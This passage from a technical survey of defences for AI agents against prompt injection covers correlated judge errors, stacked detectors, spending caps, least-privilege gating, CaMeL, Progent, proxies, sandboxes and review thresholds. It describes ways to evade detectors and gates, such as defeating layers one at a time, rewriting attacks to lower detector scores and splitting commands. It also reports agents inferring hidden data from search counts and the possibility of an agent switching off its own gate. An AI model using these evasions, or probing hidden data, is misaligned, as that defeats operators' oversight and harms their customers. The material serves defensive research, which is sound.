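Researchers have found the same pattern in other kinds of judging. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models carried as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten openly available models carried as much information as 3.5 independent judges, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. Both figures use the correction Kaur applied to correlated test cases, so they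 are not comparable with Yang's layer counts, but they support the same conclusion. Waiting for better models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors.

Some of the overlap occurs because some actions are hard for any judge. To estimate how much, Yang scored each action's difficulty using the verdicts of layers outside the pair. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which layers supplied the score and how "review" verdicts were counted. The rest may reflect a common weakness in the models, but the data are not enough to tell.

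In these corpora, both judges in a pair missed actions containing encoded or indirect commands less often than they missed plain ones, so disguise was not the main cause of joint misses. This finding is based on three or fewer joint misses per pair, and nobody had tuned the disguises against the judges, so it is weak evidence about unseen encodings.

### What a detector adds

Miss rate is a poor guide for choosing a new detector, though developers will probably look at it. Yang took each of the four possible trios of judges, found the attacks that all three missed, and counted how many of these a further detector caught. The totals below are summed over the four trios, so one attack can count more than once.

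| Detector added to three judges | Its own miss rate | New catches, "review" as a miss | New catches, "review" as a catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 | 31 |
| Rule layer with extra cloud rules | 11.1% | 86 | 31 |
| Fourth judge (average miss rate) | 13.3% | 22 | 21 |
| 50-pattern blocklist | 85.7% | 9 | 2 |

The table's miss rates count "review" as a miss. The extra cloud rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth but didn't reduce the stack's misses. On the corpus where they helped most, all four judges had already caught every attack the new rules caught. The blocklist, which misses six attacks in seven, still caught a few that three judges had missed. Yang warns against generalising from one set of extra rules, but one counterexample is enough to show that a detector's own score doesn't determine how much it helps the stack.

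Independent errors aren't enough if one detector is weak. On the 189 actions in areas the rules don't usually cover, such as cloud accounts, databases and software packages, the rule layer missed 46 of 87 attacks (52.9%). It had missed about 6% on each of the other two corpora, but Yang had used one to tune the rules and the other to patch them. At a 53% miss rate, the rule layer would let through about half of the attacks its partner misses, even if their errors were independent.

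Yang reports in a paper on AgentTrust's second version that the rules also raised false alarms on 22.4% of the harmless actions in that corpus. When the judge could only make the rules' verdicts stricter, the combination was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 85% for the judge alone. Adding the rules made the verdicts on unfamiliar material less accurate overall, even though it could only reduce the number of missed attacks.

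### When "review" counts as a catch

One judge returned "review" far more often than the others, so its miss rate is 1.4% if "review" counts as a catch and 9.8% if it counts as a miss. This choice also affects every stack that contains the judge. Stacked with the rules, the judge let 2 attacks through on the first count and 10 on the second. The rules stacked with Opus let 7 through on either count.

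Yang lists five conclusions that changed with the counting rule, and each time counting "review" as a catch favoured the judge that deferred most:

- It went from the most accurate judge to an ordinary one.
- Its correlation with the other judges rose from between 0.15 and 0.25 to at least 0.33.
- The number of attacks it added to the other three judges fell from 21 to 13, because 8 had been referrals.
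- Its apparent advantage as a judge from a different company roughly halved.
- Stacks of rules and a judge significantly beat pairs of judges in all 12 comparisons on one corpus, up from 6 of 12.

Yang's experiment had no human reviewers, so it can't show how many of that judge's 47 referrals a person would have stopped. If the furniture shop's payment system released held refunds automatically after a day, a "review" verdict would only delay the loss.

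### Combining verdicts or adding a detector

A developer with a fixed set of detectors can still choose how to combine their verdicts. Yang's counts for the three judges from Anthropic show how much this choice matters. If one objection is enough to stop an action, the trio misses only the 26 attacks that all three judges missed. If two objections are required, it misses 69, while Opus and Haiku each miss 59 alone. Majority voting did worse than either of them because the judges' misses overlapped and the third judge was weaker. The one-objection rule, however, would raise false alarms on between 18 and 38 of the 379 harmless actions.

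No way of combining verdicts can catch an attack that every detector passes, as Zabolotnii's weighted risk score showed. *WAInjectBench* (2025) tested five text detectors on prompt injections aimed at agents that browse the web. On average, the best detector caught 28% of the attacks, flagging any text that at least one detector flagged caught 31%, and majority voting caught 6%. None of the five caught any attacks in one group whose text contained no explicit instruction.

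Using a different kind of evidence helped far more than combining text detectors. The five text detectors together caught 1.4% of the malicious text in pop-up windows, while a model that looked at screenshots flagged 75% of the pages that contained them. The pop-ups changed the page's appearance in ways that the extracted text didn't show. But on one group of attacks that altered images too subtly for a person to notice, all the image detectors together caught only 13%.

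AgentTrust's rule layer had a similar gap. The extra cloud rules raised its accuracy on the outside corpus from 48% to 56%, but left it unchanged on databases, monitoring and software packages. In those categories, harmless and harmful actions often look alike. In Yang's example, an engineer fixing a fault and a thief trying to break into other systems use the same command to read a stored password. A Claude Opus judge scored 78% to 86% in these categories, compared with 29% to 59% for the rules, by weighing details such as where the data was going. But when the commands are identical, the judge also needs outside information, such as who asked for the password and for what task.

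For the shop, checking whether the receiving account paid for the order would add a new kind of detector, while a fourth model reading the customer's email would only assess the same words again.

### An attacker needs one of the seven

The joint miss rate of 1.3% comes from attacks that were not chosen to get past this gate. It is roughly the relevant number for mass-mailed attacks, and cutting the misses from 59 to 7 is a large gain. But a determined attacker needs only one attack that passes both layers, and seven did. Yang therefore warns operators not to treat a count near two layers as protection against an attacker who looks for the joint misses. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that the attacks two widely used detectors missed were still effective, succeeding 39% to 44% of the time, about as often as the ones they caught.

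Stacking different detectors does make an attacker's search longer. Suppose an attacker tries attacks at random from a population like Yang's. Getting past the Opus judge takes 9.5 tries on average, getting past both Opus and Haiku takes 19, and getting past the rules and Opus takes 80. If the shop closes an account after three denials, getting past the rules and Opus requires about 27 accounts, compared with 4 for Opus alone.

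That advantage shrinks if the attacker can defeat the layers one at a time. Finding a form that the rules pass takes about 7.5 tries. If the attacker can then reword the request while keeping that form, another 9.5 tries get it past the judge, for a total of 17 instead of 80. AgentTrust's rules are public, so the attacker could find that form in private, and the shop would see only the 9.5 tries against the judge. Real attackers can't always separate the two tasks, because a change that helps the request pass the judge may trigger a rule.

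In a small example from Munirathinam, an attacker rewrote 20 injections so that one detector missed all of them, but the other detectors in the engine still blocked at least 14. However, the attacker targeted only that one detector and left in the blatant commands that the engine's keyword rules look for.

When attackers target a whole stack of detectors, it protects less than tests of the individual detectors suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older and weakly protected language model, and ran an automated search for jailbreaks. One safeguard, a separate classifier, provided nearly all the protection. For the other six, the overlap between attacks on each one alone predicted that 47% of harmful requests would get through all of them, but the search succeeded on 57% when it attacked them together. The best of the six let through 65% on its own, so adding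 the other five helped less than half as much as predicted. None of the four pairs of safeguards tested did better than the stronger safeguard in the pair.

Even the strong classifier's effectiveness depended on the type of attack. It let through 3% of the attacks from the automated search, but 19% of those from a language model that rewrote its requests after reading the replies, even though the language model made only about a thirtieth as many attempts. These were jailbreaks of small models, so the percentages don't carry over to an agent's gate. But they show that a layer that looks indispensable against one attacker can be much weaker against another.

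The full stack of seven also refused more harmless requests than its safeguards did separately. With no safeguards, Vicuna refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each safeguard separately, 60 of the prompts were refused by at least one. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Some of the safeguards alter the prompt or the model's instructions, which changes what the later ones receive. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts chosen to provoke needless refusals, the stack answered two.

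## Which controls limit the damage when nothing detects the attack?

If every detector in a gate misses an attack, the remaining protection comes from limits on what the agent can do. An operator can estimate the loss from attacks as

expected loss = attempts × miss rate × loss per success.

This formula counts every missed attack as a success. If the furniture shop receives 2,000 attacks a year, misses 0.5% of them and loses 900 euros each time, it should expect to lose 9,000 euros a year. But an attacker who finds a disguise that always works can replay it, which raises the miss rate for those attempts to 100%. Twenty such attempts would cost 18,000 euros.

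Better detectors reduce only the miss rate, and nobody knows how high that rate is for unseen attack families. The shop can limit the number and size of refunds without knowing the miss rate.

### Spending and rate limits

Suppose the payment system lets the agent make at most five refunds a day without approval, each of at most 50 euros. Unapproved refunds can then cost the shop at most 5 × 50 = 250 euros a day. This limit doesn't depend on the number of attempts or the miss rate, so it holds whether the attacker used Base64, a polite request or a method nobody has described yet.

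The shop needs both limits. With only the 50-euro limit, an attacker could split a 900-euro refund into 18 payments, and with only the daily limit of five refunds, each refund could be any size. The daily limit must also apply to all customers combined, because an attacker can open more accounts.

If nobody notices the theft for 30 days, a loss of 250 euros a day adds up to 7,500 euros. A further limit of 1,000 euros over any 30 days would reduce that to 1,000 euros, but the shop could lose another 1,000 in each additional 30 days without detection. The daily cap also delays honest customers. On a day with twelve honest refunds, at least seven must wait for the bookkeeper, and an attacker could deliberately use up the day's allowance.

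A cap on actions works only if the system counts each action before carrying it out. *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write and revise protective code around other agents. In a simulated telecom company, an agent sent several calls at once, and all of them passed because the counter advanced only after a call finished. The revised code counted each call before running it. In one attack, it allowed eight changes and blocked twelve, and the agent still completed the user's legitimate request.

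The damage from a data leak is harder to cap than a loss of money, because the shop can't take back a customer's address. The shop can still limit the agent to the records named in each support ticket, and to 20 records a day. An undetected attack would then expose at most 20 customers a day, although the limit doesn't reduce the harm to each of them.

### Routing by effect

A gate can route an action according to its effects, without judging whether someone has tampered with the agent. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) sorts tools into three levels of risk. Low-risk tools only read or summarise. Medium-risk tools make changes that the user can reverse. High-risk tools do something irreversible, move something of value or have an effect that outsiders can see. A tool that falls between two levels gets the higher one, because an unnecessary check does less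 harm than an unguarded payment.

The shop could turn these levels into routes:

| Effect | Example | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Reads data for the task | Look up the order named in the ticket | Execute |
| Makes a reversible change | Save a draft reply | Execute and keep the old version |
| Moves a small sum to a known account | Refund 40 euros to the account that paid | Execute and count it against the cap |
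| Moves a large sum, or can't be undone | Refund 900 euros to a new account, or delete order records | Hold for a person |

The 900-euro refund takes the same route however convincing the email is.

Taneja and Weber's gate assigns each shell command to one of 33 classes of effect. If a command matches several classes, the gate uses the most severe, and if it matches none, the gate treats it as a generic shell command instead of approving it. The agent can earn permission to act unattended for one kind of action on one resource, such as writing documentation in a particular folder. The agent can never earn that permission for 13 of the classes, including reading credentials.

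Taneja and Weber's software grants it after ten clean approvals, which is weak evidence. By the zero-event formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/10), ten clean approvals can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9% at 95% confidence. An operator who tolerates a 2% failure rate would need 149 clean approvals. Taneja and Weber propose setting the threshold from the operator's tolerance, but the released version still uses ten. Even 149 approvals would be evidence only about ordinary use, not about how the agent behaves under attack.

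Routing by effect can stop actions that a malware detector is right to pass. Taneja and Weber examined 29,257 public skills that three scanners and a model judge had all rated clean. Their gate flagged 705 of these as instructing the agent to do something that many operators forbid, mostly downloading and running code from the internet. The 705 came from 135 publishers, but one publisher accounted for 506. In a manual check of 100, the gate had classified 92 correctly, and none of the 92 showed signs of malice.

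They then had an agent install 53 clean-rated skills that documented such actions. The agent attempted a forbidden action with 23 of them, and the gate stopped it every time. The 95% interval for the gate's success rate is 85% to 100%. No attacker was trying to disguise the commands in this test.

### Removing tools the agent doesn't need

Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the permissions its current task requires, so an agent that summarises complaints should not have access to the refund tool. Iyer and Babu apply this principle through Risk-Aware Causal Gating, which decides at each step which tools the agent can call.

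To issue a refund, the system first plans a sequence of tools, preferring a longer safe route to a shorter dangerous one. It then shows the agent only the tools for the next step. A risky tool also needs an authorisation fact, such as "the receiving account paid for this order", which only a trusted check may record. Until then, the system hides the refund tool from the agent, and the platform rejects any attempt to call it. If no trusted check can supply the fact, the system stops and asks for help.

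Iyer and Babu tested Risk-Aware Causal Gating on simulated email, calendar and file tasks with planted instructions. Seven language models made the attacker's high-risk call in 25% of trials when a filter showed them only the tools needed next but ignored risk. With Risk-Aware Causal Gating, none of them made that call, and all seven still finished the tasks that needed an authorised high-risk action.

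All seven models scored exactly 25%, although they differed greatly in size. That share matches the 20 tasks out of 80 that Iyer and Babu had built with a dangerous shortcut, so the test's design determined the figure more than the models' judgment did. The zero also follows from the design, since an agent can't call a tool that the platform withholds. It is more informative that the agents could still do their work, although they used about 17% more tokens, the units of text that models process. When the researchers set the penalty for risky routes too low, no attacks succeeded, but half of the tasks that needed authorisation failed.

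The protection depends on where the authorisation fact comes from. If the text of an email can set "recipient confirmed", an attacker can authorise their own attack. Iyer and Babu report that the defence collapses in that case. They also treat misuse of a tool after proper authorisation as out of scope. In one of their tasks, the agent reads an email, drafts a reply and then gains access to the sending tool. An instruction planted in that email could still change what the reply says.

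### An adaptive test of Progent

Progent applies least privilege to individual tool calls. Its rules specify which tools the agent may use and which values it may pass to them, and ordinary code checks every call against these rules. A language model writes the rules from the user's request, and by default it can loosen them after reading what a tool returns. An attacker may therefore be able to use that output to get the model to permit the harmful action.

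*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* tests this weakness on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in simulated office work. The adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a necessary step that someone had already approved. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over three runs.

| Application | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
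|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack messages | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Email and calendar | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The email and calendar tasks don't test Progent, because the undefended agent ignored every planted instruction in them. Without those tasks, the means are 38.7%, 6.4% and 4.0%, still a sixfold reduction under the standard attack.

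The adaptive attack may have done worse because it was a poor attack. Because its wording seemed routine to the model writing the rules, the agent was probably also less likely to treat it as a command. The test used one handwritten template against Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on eight user tasks per application. The three runs gave similar results but repeated the same tasks, so they show little about other tasks. The company that ran the test also builds security tools of this kind.

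*guardscope* (2026) calls this the only published adaptive test of a monitor that enforces a policy, but Progent's developers had already attacked the same rule-writing model and reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. Neither test used an optimised attack with access to the models' internal parameters. Nobody has yet tested Progent with the kind of search that broke most of the defences Nasr and colleagues examined.

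### Rules on where untrusted data may flow

A rule can restrict what an agent does after it has read untrusted material. *Adaptive Evaluation* traces this approach to an integrity model that Biba described in 1977, in which a program that reads untrusted data drops to that data's level of trust and may not authorise an action that requires a higher one. Under such a rule, the furniture shop's agent could not issue refunds after reading a customer's email. This would prevent the hostile email from triggering a refund, but it would also block most honest refunds, since they begin with an email too.

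CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is the standard design for tracking individual pieces of data instead. Suppose an employee asks the agent to refund the order mentioned in the latest complaint. A language model that sees only this trusted request writes a short program that opens the email, finds the order number, looks up the order, and refunds the account that paid. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the order number. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may receive it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the policy.

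If the email tells the agent to refund a different account, it may fool the second model, but that model can't add a step to the program. The policy can also forbid any refund whose destination came from an email. The attacker can still supply a false order number, which would send the money to whoever paid for that order. The shop would lose money, but the attacker would gain nothing unless they had placed that order.

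According to *Adaptive Evaluation*, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack in its developers' test, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack of the kind CaMeL covers succeeded. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

The design has known gaps. Some tasks require untrusted content to determine the action, such as "if this email asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar". CaMeL asks the user to approve such actions, but an attacker can try to deceive the user. It also does not stop a planted instruction from producing a misleading summary, because a summary involves no forbidden tool call. Labels can also be wrong from the start, for instance when an employee pastes hostile text into a request that the system treats as trusted.

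Information can also leak without anyone sending it. If a program stops with an error only when a customer's balance is above a certain amount, an observer who sees the error learns that the balance is above that amount. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two such indirect leaks in CaMeL itself.

### Before the tool call or after it

A control after the action may be able to hide the result but can't always undo it. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) compared a reviewer of the agent's messages with a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the business systems it uses.

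The proxy translates each call into an action on a specific resource and checks it against two policies. The data owner's policy sets the most that any agent may do, and the agent builder's policy can only tighten that limit. The proxy can block the call, hold it or narrow it, for example by restricting a search to one project. It also removes forbidden records and fields from the returned data before the agent reads it.

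The test used 71 tasks on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for tracking work and support requests. Millstone and colleagues counted a failure if protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change went through. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, the failure rate was 58.6% with the reviewer and 0.0% with the proxy. The reviewer needed 930 extra model calls, and the proxy needed none.

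This measure favours the proxy because it counts a failure whenever protected data reaches the agent, even if the reviewer then keeps it out of the answer. For refunds, though, timing is decisive, because a reviewer who reads "I have refunded 900 euros" can rewrite the sentence, but only after the money has gone.

Written instructions had a similar weakness. Across four models, adding six data-handling rules to the agent's prompt reduced exact disclosures in its answers from 27.5% to 3.7% of trials, but forbidden changes fell only from 8.1% to 5.5%. When Millstone and colleagues also added the proxy, no forbidden changes went through.

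The proxy also reduced failures on 20 tasks where an attacking model could revise its request over as many as 15 turns. The attacker caused a failure in 173 of 231 runs with the written rules alone and in 2 of 227 with the proxy added. Millstone and colleagues work for the company that built the proxy, and they tested it on simulated systems that were simpler than real ones. They designed a limit on cumulative actions but didn't include it in the released software, so their results provide no evidence about spending caps.

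### Disposable execution

Coding agents need to run code, and a list of approved refunds or database queries can't cover everything the code might do. An operator can instead run each tool in a temporary environment with few permissions and destroy the environment afterwards.

In *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) designed such a system, CompGuard, for attacks that combine individually harmless tools. In their example, one tool checks a configuration file that contains passwords and writes a report, but has no network access. Another tool sends reports to a team's web address, but isn't allowed to read password files. If the agent runs them in turn, the second tool may send out passwords that the first copied into its report.

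Under CompGuard, each tool comes with a list of the files, internet domains and settings it needs. When the agent calls a tool, CompGuard issues a permission that covers only that tool and that turn. The operating system blocks access to files outside the permitted areas, and all network traffic goes through a proxy that accepts only approved domains. When the tool finishes, CompGuard kills its processes and deletes the temporary environment, so the next tool can't inherit an open connection.

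Files that remain in the project can still carry information from one turn to the next, so CompGuard also records which files contain confidential data and checks outgoing reports against that record.

In Shah and Kathrotia's test, three versions of Google's Gemini Flash carried out 72.9% to 84.5% of the attack chains when unprotected. With CompGuard, 0.0% to 0.8% of attacks succeeded before it destroyed the environment, and the agents still solved 98.0% of ordinary programming tasks. Five scanners that inspected the tools one at a time correctly flagged none of them, since no single tool contained an attack.

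A disposable environment protects the computer, but not the outside systems the agent is allowed to reach. If the shop ran its agent this way and approved the payment provider's domain, a fraudulent refund would remain after the environment is deleted. The shop would therefore need both isolation and a limit that the payment provider enforces.

### Do these controls work without recognising attacks?

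The refund cap barely depends on recognising anything, because the payment system needs only the refund amount and the day's count. The other controls have to recognise something, such as sensitive data or the effect of a command, though they don't need to recognise an attack.

Millstone and colleagues measured part of this dependence by adding their proxy's functions in stages. With controls on whole records, 46.7% of trials were free of failures. Removing forbidden fields raised this share to 69.4%, and masking other fields and limiting changes raised it to 88.6%. The share reached 100% only when the proxy also searched free text for patterns resembling secrets such as passwords. That search is a detector, and they promise only best effort for it because it could miss a secret in an unfamiliar format. CompGuard likewise identifies some confidential data by names such as "password" and by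 how random the characters look.

A gate that infers a command's effects from its text can get them wrong when the command is disguised. Taneja and Weber rewrote dangerous commands in eight ways that left their effects unchanged. Their gate detected the danger in 75% of the 59 rewrites. With each method counted equally, the average was only 52%, because the methods with the most examples were also the easiest to detect. The gate detected none of the three rewrites that split the dangerous action across several commands. An agent can also split an action this way without an attacker. In one of their trials, an agent's ordinary installation failed, and it then divided the download into separate steps on its own initiative.

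When a program tries to open a forbidden file, the operating system can refuse, whether the command was plain, encoded or spread over several steps. For this reason, Shah and Kathrotia enforce CompGuard's file and network limits in the operating system.

A control enforces its policy even when the policy is wrong. If the shop's owner sets the refund limit to 5,000 euros instead of 50, the payment system will allow a loss a hundred times as large. Millstone and colleagues note that software can check policies for contradictions and rules that never apply, but can't check whether they match what the organisation wants. Iyer and Babu's system has the same weakness if someone labels a dangerous tool as low-risk.

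Some attacks do harm using only actions the policy allows. Li and colleagues counted these by testing their protective code on 1,050 attacks in three settings: a computer's file system, a finance company and a telecom company. Without the code, 479 attacks succeeded, compared with 105 when it was in place.

The code often stopped attacks without finding the attack text. In one finance test, a planted instruction turned the user's order to buy 45 shares into an order to sell. The code did not identify the instruction, but it rejected the sale because the user had asked to buy.

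That comparison doesn't help when the attack keeps the requested action but corrupts its content. With or without the protection, scams aimed at the finance company's clients succeeded in 9 of 15 trials, attempts to promote options trades in 3 of 10, and financial fraud at the telecom company in 5 of 30. The agent was allowed to email that client or discuss that account, and the harm was in what it wrote. The samples are small, but Li and colleagues found no check that could separate these messages from legitimate ones.

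The comparison also fails if the user is malicious. Of the 105 attacks that still succeeded, 66 were harmful requests from the user. A dishonest employee of the furniture shop could ask the agent for a fraudulent refund, and the action would match the request, though the cap would still limit the loss.

Millstone and colleagues found a related problem in which permitted searches revealed hidden data. Their proxy hid customers' email addresses, but one agent repeatedly searched for records whose address contained particular text and used the match counts to work out part of an address. In four of 1,065 trials, an agent worked out an exact address from a visible name and the company's usual format. Limiting the number of searches might help with the first problem, but preventing the second would require hiding the name as well.

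**Gates within the agent's reach.** *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) applies Anderson's 1972 test, which requires a trustworthy monitor to check every access, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. Rules in an agent's prompt fail all three requirements, because only the model that should obey the rules enforces them.

Moving the gate outside the model isn't enough if the agent can still change the gate. Taneja and Weber's gate runs on the same computer as the agent, so an agent that can run shell commands could edit the configuration that activates it. Their software signs its records, which lets an operator tell if someone has altered them, but the agent could still switch off the gate. The shop should set its refund limit with the payment provider, protected by a password the agent doesn't have.

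### The cost in usefulness

These controls also block legitimate work, and how much they block varies greatly between tests. In the table, AgentDyn is a harder successor to AgentDojo, with longer tasks and some legitimate instructions in outside content. DecodingTrust-Agent is the benchmark the 1,050 attacks came from.

| Control | Test | Tasks completed without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, by its developers | 84% | 77% |
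| CaMeL | AgentDojo, by Li and colleagues | 71.5% | 41.0% |
| CaMeL | AgentDyn, by Li and colleagues | 73.3% | 0.0% |
| Progent | AgentDojo, in *Adaptive Evaluation* | 45.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent | AgentDojo, by Li and colleagues | 71.5% | 75.3% |
| Progent | AgentDyn, by Li and colleagues | 73.3% | 9.7% |
| Progent | DecodingTrust-Agent, by Li and colleagues | 83.1% | 56.4% |
| EvoSafeHarness | DecodingTrust-Agent, by Li and colleagues | 83.1% | 79.8% |
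| Millstone and colleagues' proxy | Simulated Jira and ServiceNow | 79.1% | 60.9% |

Li and colleagues adapted CaMeL and Progent to their own test system and used one version of each throughout, but they tailored EvoSafeHarness to every model and setting, so the comparison favours their own design. The models also differed between tests, which may explain part of the gap between CaMeL's two AgentDojo results. Still, CaMeL's complete failure on AgentDyn makes sense, because CaMeL fixes its plan before reading any outside content, and many AgentDyn tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading that content.

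In *Adaptive Evaluation*, Progent also required about 15 times as many model calls per task, mostly to write and update its rules, while a fixed refund limit requires no model calls.

A fall in completed tasks can overstate how much useful work a control prevents if some of those tasks should never have gone ahead. In Millstone and colleagues' test, the baseline completion rate of 79.1% includes tasks the agent completed by exposing protected data or making a forbidden change. Adding the proxy raised the rate of safely completed tasks from 22.0% to 58.9%. They chose tasks on which the policy would usually intervene, so neither figure estimates how often the proxy would obstruct ordinary work.

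Some of the loss in completed tasks is avoidable. For one of the telecom agents, Li and colleagues' search added a general safety instruction on top of the specific checks. The instruction stopped no more attacks and lowered the agent's completion rate on harmless test tasks from 100% to 90%. The search later removed the instruction.

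## When should an unfamiliar action go to quarantine or a human?

Suppose none of the rules in the furniture shop's gate cover an action. The gate can allow the action and rely on the spending limits, refuse it and lose some legitimate work, or hold it until somebody knows more. Quarantine suits material that can wait and that a person couldn't judge by reading, such as a skill with an unreadable script. The skill stays uninstalled while someone runs it in an isolated environment. Asking a person is more useful when the decision depends on a fact the gate can't check, such as whether the owner promised a customer an unusual refund.

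*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a common arrangement called the approval gate, in which deny rules first block dangerous actions, allow rules then pass low-risk ones, and a person reviews the rest. An unfamiliar action therefore goes to review, whereas AgentTrust allows it by default. If the allow rules cover few actions, the reviewer has to approve nearly everything and may stop reading the requests, so most operators will need narrower criteria for holding an action.

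### Six triggers

| Trigger | An unseen attack it would hold | An unseen attack it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The gate can't decode or parse the content | A note in an unknown encoding | A polite request in plain words |
| A detector has low confidence | A text that partly resembles known attacks | A text that the detector scores as plainly harmless |
| Detectors disagree | An attack that exploits one kind of detector | An attack in a blind spot that the detectors share |
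| The action is unlike past ones | The agent's first refund to an account abroad | A refund of the usual size on a real order |
| The gate recently denied something similar | A second attempt at a blocked refund through another tool | An attack that succeeds the first time |
| The stakes are high | A 900-euro refund, however well disguised | A series of small refunds |

Only the last trigger does not depend on how the attack looks. It does not apply to small refunds, so the shop still needs its daily cap.

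Failed decoding is a good reason to quarantine content, but the gate has to detect the failure first. Hu and Wang tested an attack that turned a program into ordinary-looking words, so a gate would have found nothing to decode. Harmless content can also fail to parse, for instance when an attachment is damaged. ClawSentry, a gate I describe below, sends an unresolved script to a model for review instead of blocking it outright.

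Flagging everything unfamiliar catches too much harmless input. *Confidently Wrong* reports that an early detector, trained on short prompts, flagged almost every document from another source, harmless or not, because it had learned to recognise a change of subject matter. In the same study, a simple classifier could distinguish three new sets of attacks from the original set almost perfectly, yet the main detectors still caught one of those sets, the jailbreaks, well. An unfamiliar appearance therefore didn't indicate which attacks the detectors would miss.

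Holding an action when two detectors disagree is more selective. Another of the study's experiments added a sentence to about 210 malicious texts to assure the classifier that the content was safe. A language-model judge then missed 81% of them, up from 71%. Meta's detector Prompt-Guard-2 missed 4%, down from 56%, because the added sentence resembled an attack. The two would have disagreed on at least three-quarters of the texts. But detectors that make the same mistake don't disagree, so this trigger would have held none of the 29 attacks that Yang's Opus and Haiku judges both passed.

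### Why low confidence is a weak trigger

A detector usually returns a probability that a text is an attack. The gate could block high scores, allow low ones and send the middle range to a person. That would help if missed attacks tended to score in the middle.

*Confidently Wrong* tested this with three publicly released detectors, one from ProtectAI and two sizes of Prompt-Guard-2. It set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in an ordinary benchmark, then kept that threshold for other kinds of attack. The fourth detector was a language model asked to judge the same texts. The table gives their miss rates.

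| Kind of attack | ProtectAI | Prompt-Guard-2, larger | Prompt-Guard-2, smaller | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% | 31.2% |
| Jailbreak | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| Harmful content planted in a document | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% | 46.7% |
| Hijack planted in a document | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% | 80.5% |

The miss rates varied widely, but confidence in the wrong verdicts hardly changed. Wherever one of the three released detectors missed at least ten attacks, it rated those attacks 99.0% to 99.9% likely to be harmless, on average. For the judge, the average rounded to 100%. A gate that sent only scores between 10% and 90% to a person would have let the typical missed attack through.

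The low thresholds partly explain this result. They were between 0.4% and 2.8%, and an attack is missed only if it scores below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.4%, every miss is therefore at least 99.6% "confident". In the study's check for this effect, however, missed attacks scored well below the thresholds on average, by a factor of two to thirty.

All four detectors did worst on hijacks, which are instructions that change what the agent does but contain nothing harmful in themselves, such as telling it to answer in another language. The detectors reacted mainly to harmful wording, which hijacks lack. Surrounding text could also hide an instruction. ProtectAI's detector gave one group of harmlessly worded instructions an average score of 52% alone and 7% inside documents. The length of the documents didn't cause the drop, since such instructions scored 60% with 600 characters of meaningless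 padding and 0.7% with 600 characters of coherent text.

Sending much lower scores to review would mostly add harmless documents to the queue for ProtectAI's detector, because it scored them higher than hijacks more often than not. The judge, by contrast, scored a random hijack above a random harmless document 91% of the time, so its ranking was useful even though its threshold was in the wrong place. An operator could send the few percent of documents it scores highest to review, even if those scores are low. The study concludes that holding low-confidence items would help least where operators need it most. That is right for a fixed middle band of scores, but too pessimistic for a detector that still ranks attacks above harmless texts.

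An attacker who can query a detector can also lower the score it gives an attack. An automated rewriter raised the larger Prompt-Guard-2 model's miss rate from 59% to 99% on 91 attacks. Many rewrites no longer worked, but about 15% of the attacks passed the detector and still succeeded against the target model.

### What a calibrated threshold guarantees

Selective classification systems answer some cases and pass the rest to someone else. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) tested how well the thresholds of such systems meet their stated guarantees. The tests used detectors of faulty machine sounds and AI-generated images, but a gate that chooses between "allow" and "review" has the same statistical problem.

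An operator first chooses a maximum error rate among accepted items, α, such as 5%. A calibrated threshold then guarantees that the true error rate stays within α, except for a small probability, δ, that the calibration data is unrepresentative by chance.

An uncertified rule that picks the loosest threshold keeping errors within budget on the calibration data can exceed that budget on new data. With 200 calibration items and a 5% budget, this happened in 49% to 73% of trials on new synthetic data. The rule searches many thresholds and tends to select one that had few calibration errors by chance.

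A certified rule adds a margin for luck and for the search. If it accepts k calibration items without an error, out of n in total, it can certify the budget when

k ≥ ln(n/δ) / −ln(1 − α).

With n = 200, δ = 10% and α = 5%, the operator needs 149 clean items. When the calibration and test data came from the same mixture, certified rules exceeded their budgets in none of 2,700 synthetic runs and 2 of 3,000 runs on real detector scores. But they often accepted very little, and with weak detectors they accepted almost nothing.

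This guarantee also holds only if new items are statistically interchangeable with the calibration items. Zhou and Wang broke this condition by calibrating on three synthetic groups and testing on three others. The best certified rule never exceeded its 10% budget on random splits of the same data, but on unseen groups it did so in 27% of trials, above the δ of 10%.

Whether the rule exceeded its budget depended on which image generators produced the test images. With seven generators and a 20% budget, the rule never exceeded the budget when the test set included images from at most one of the three hardest generators. It did so in 21% of trials with two of them and in every trial with all three.

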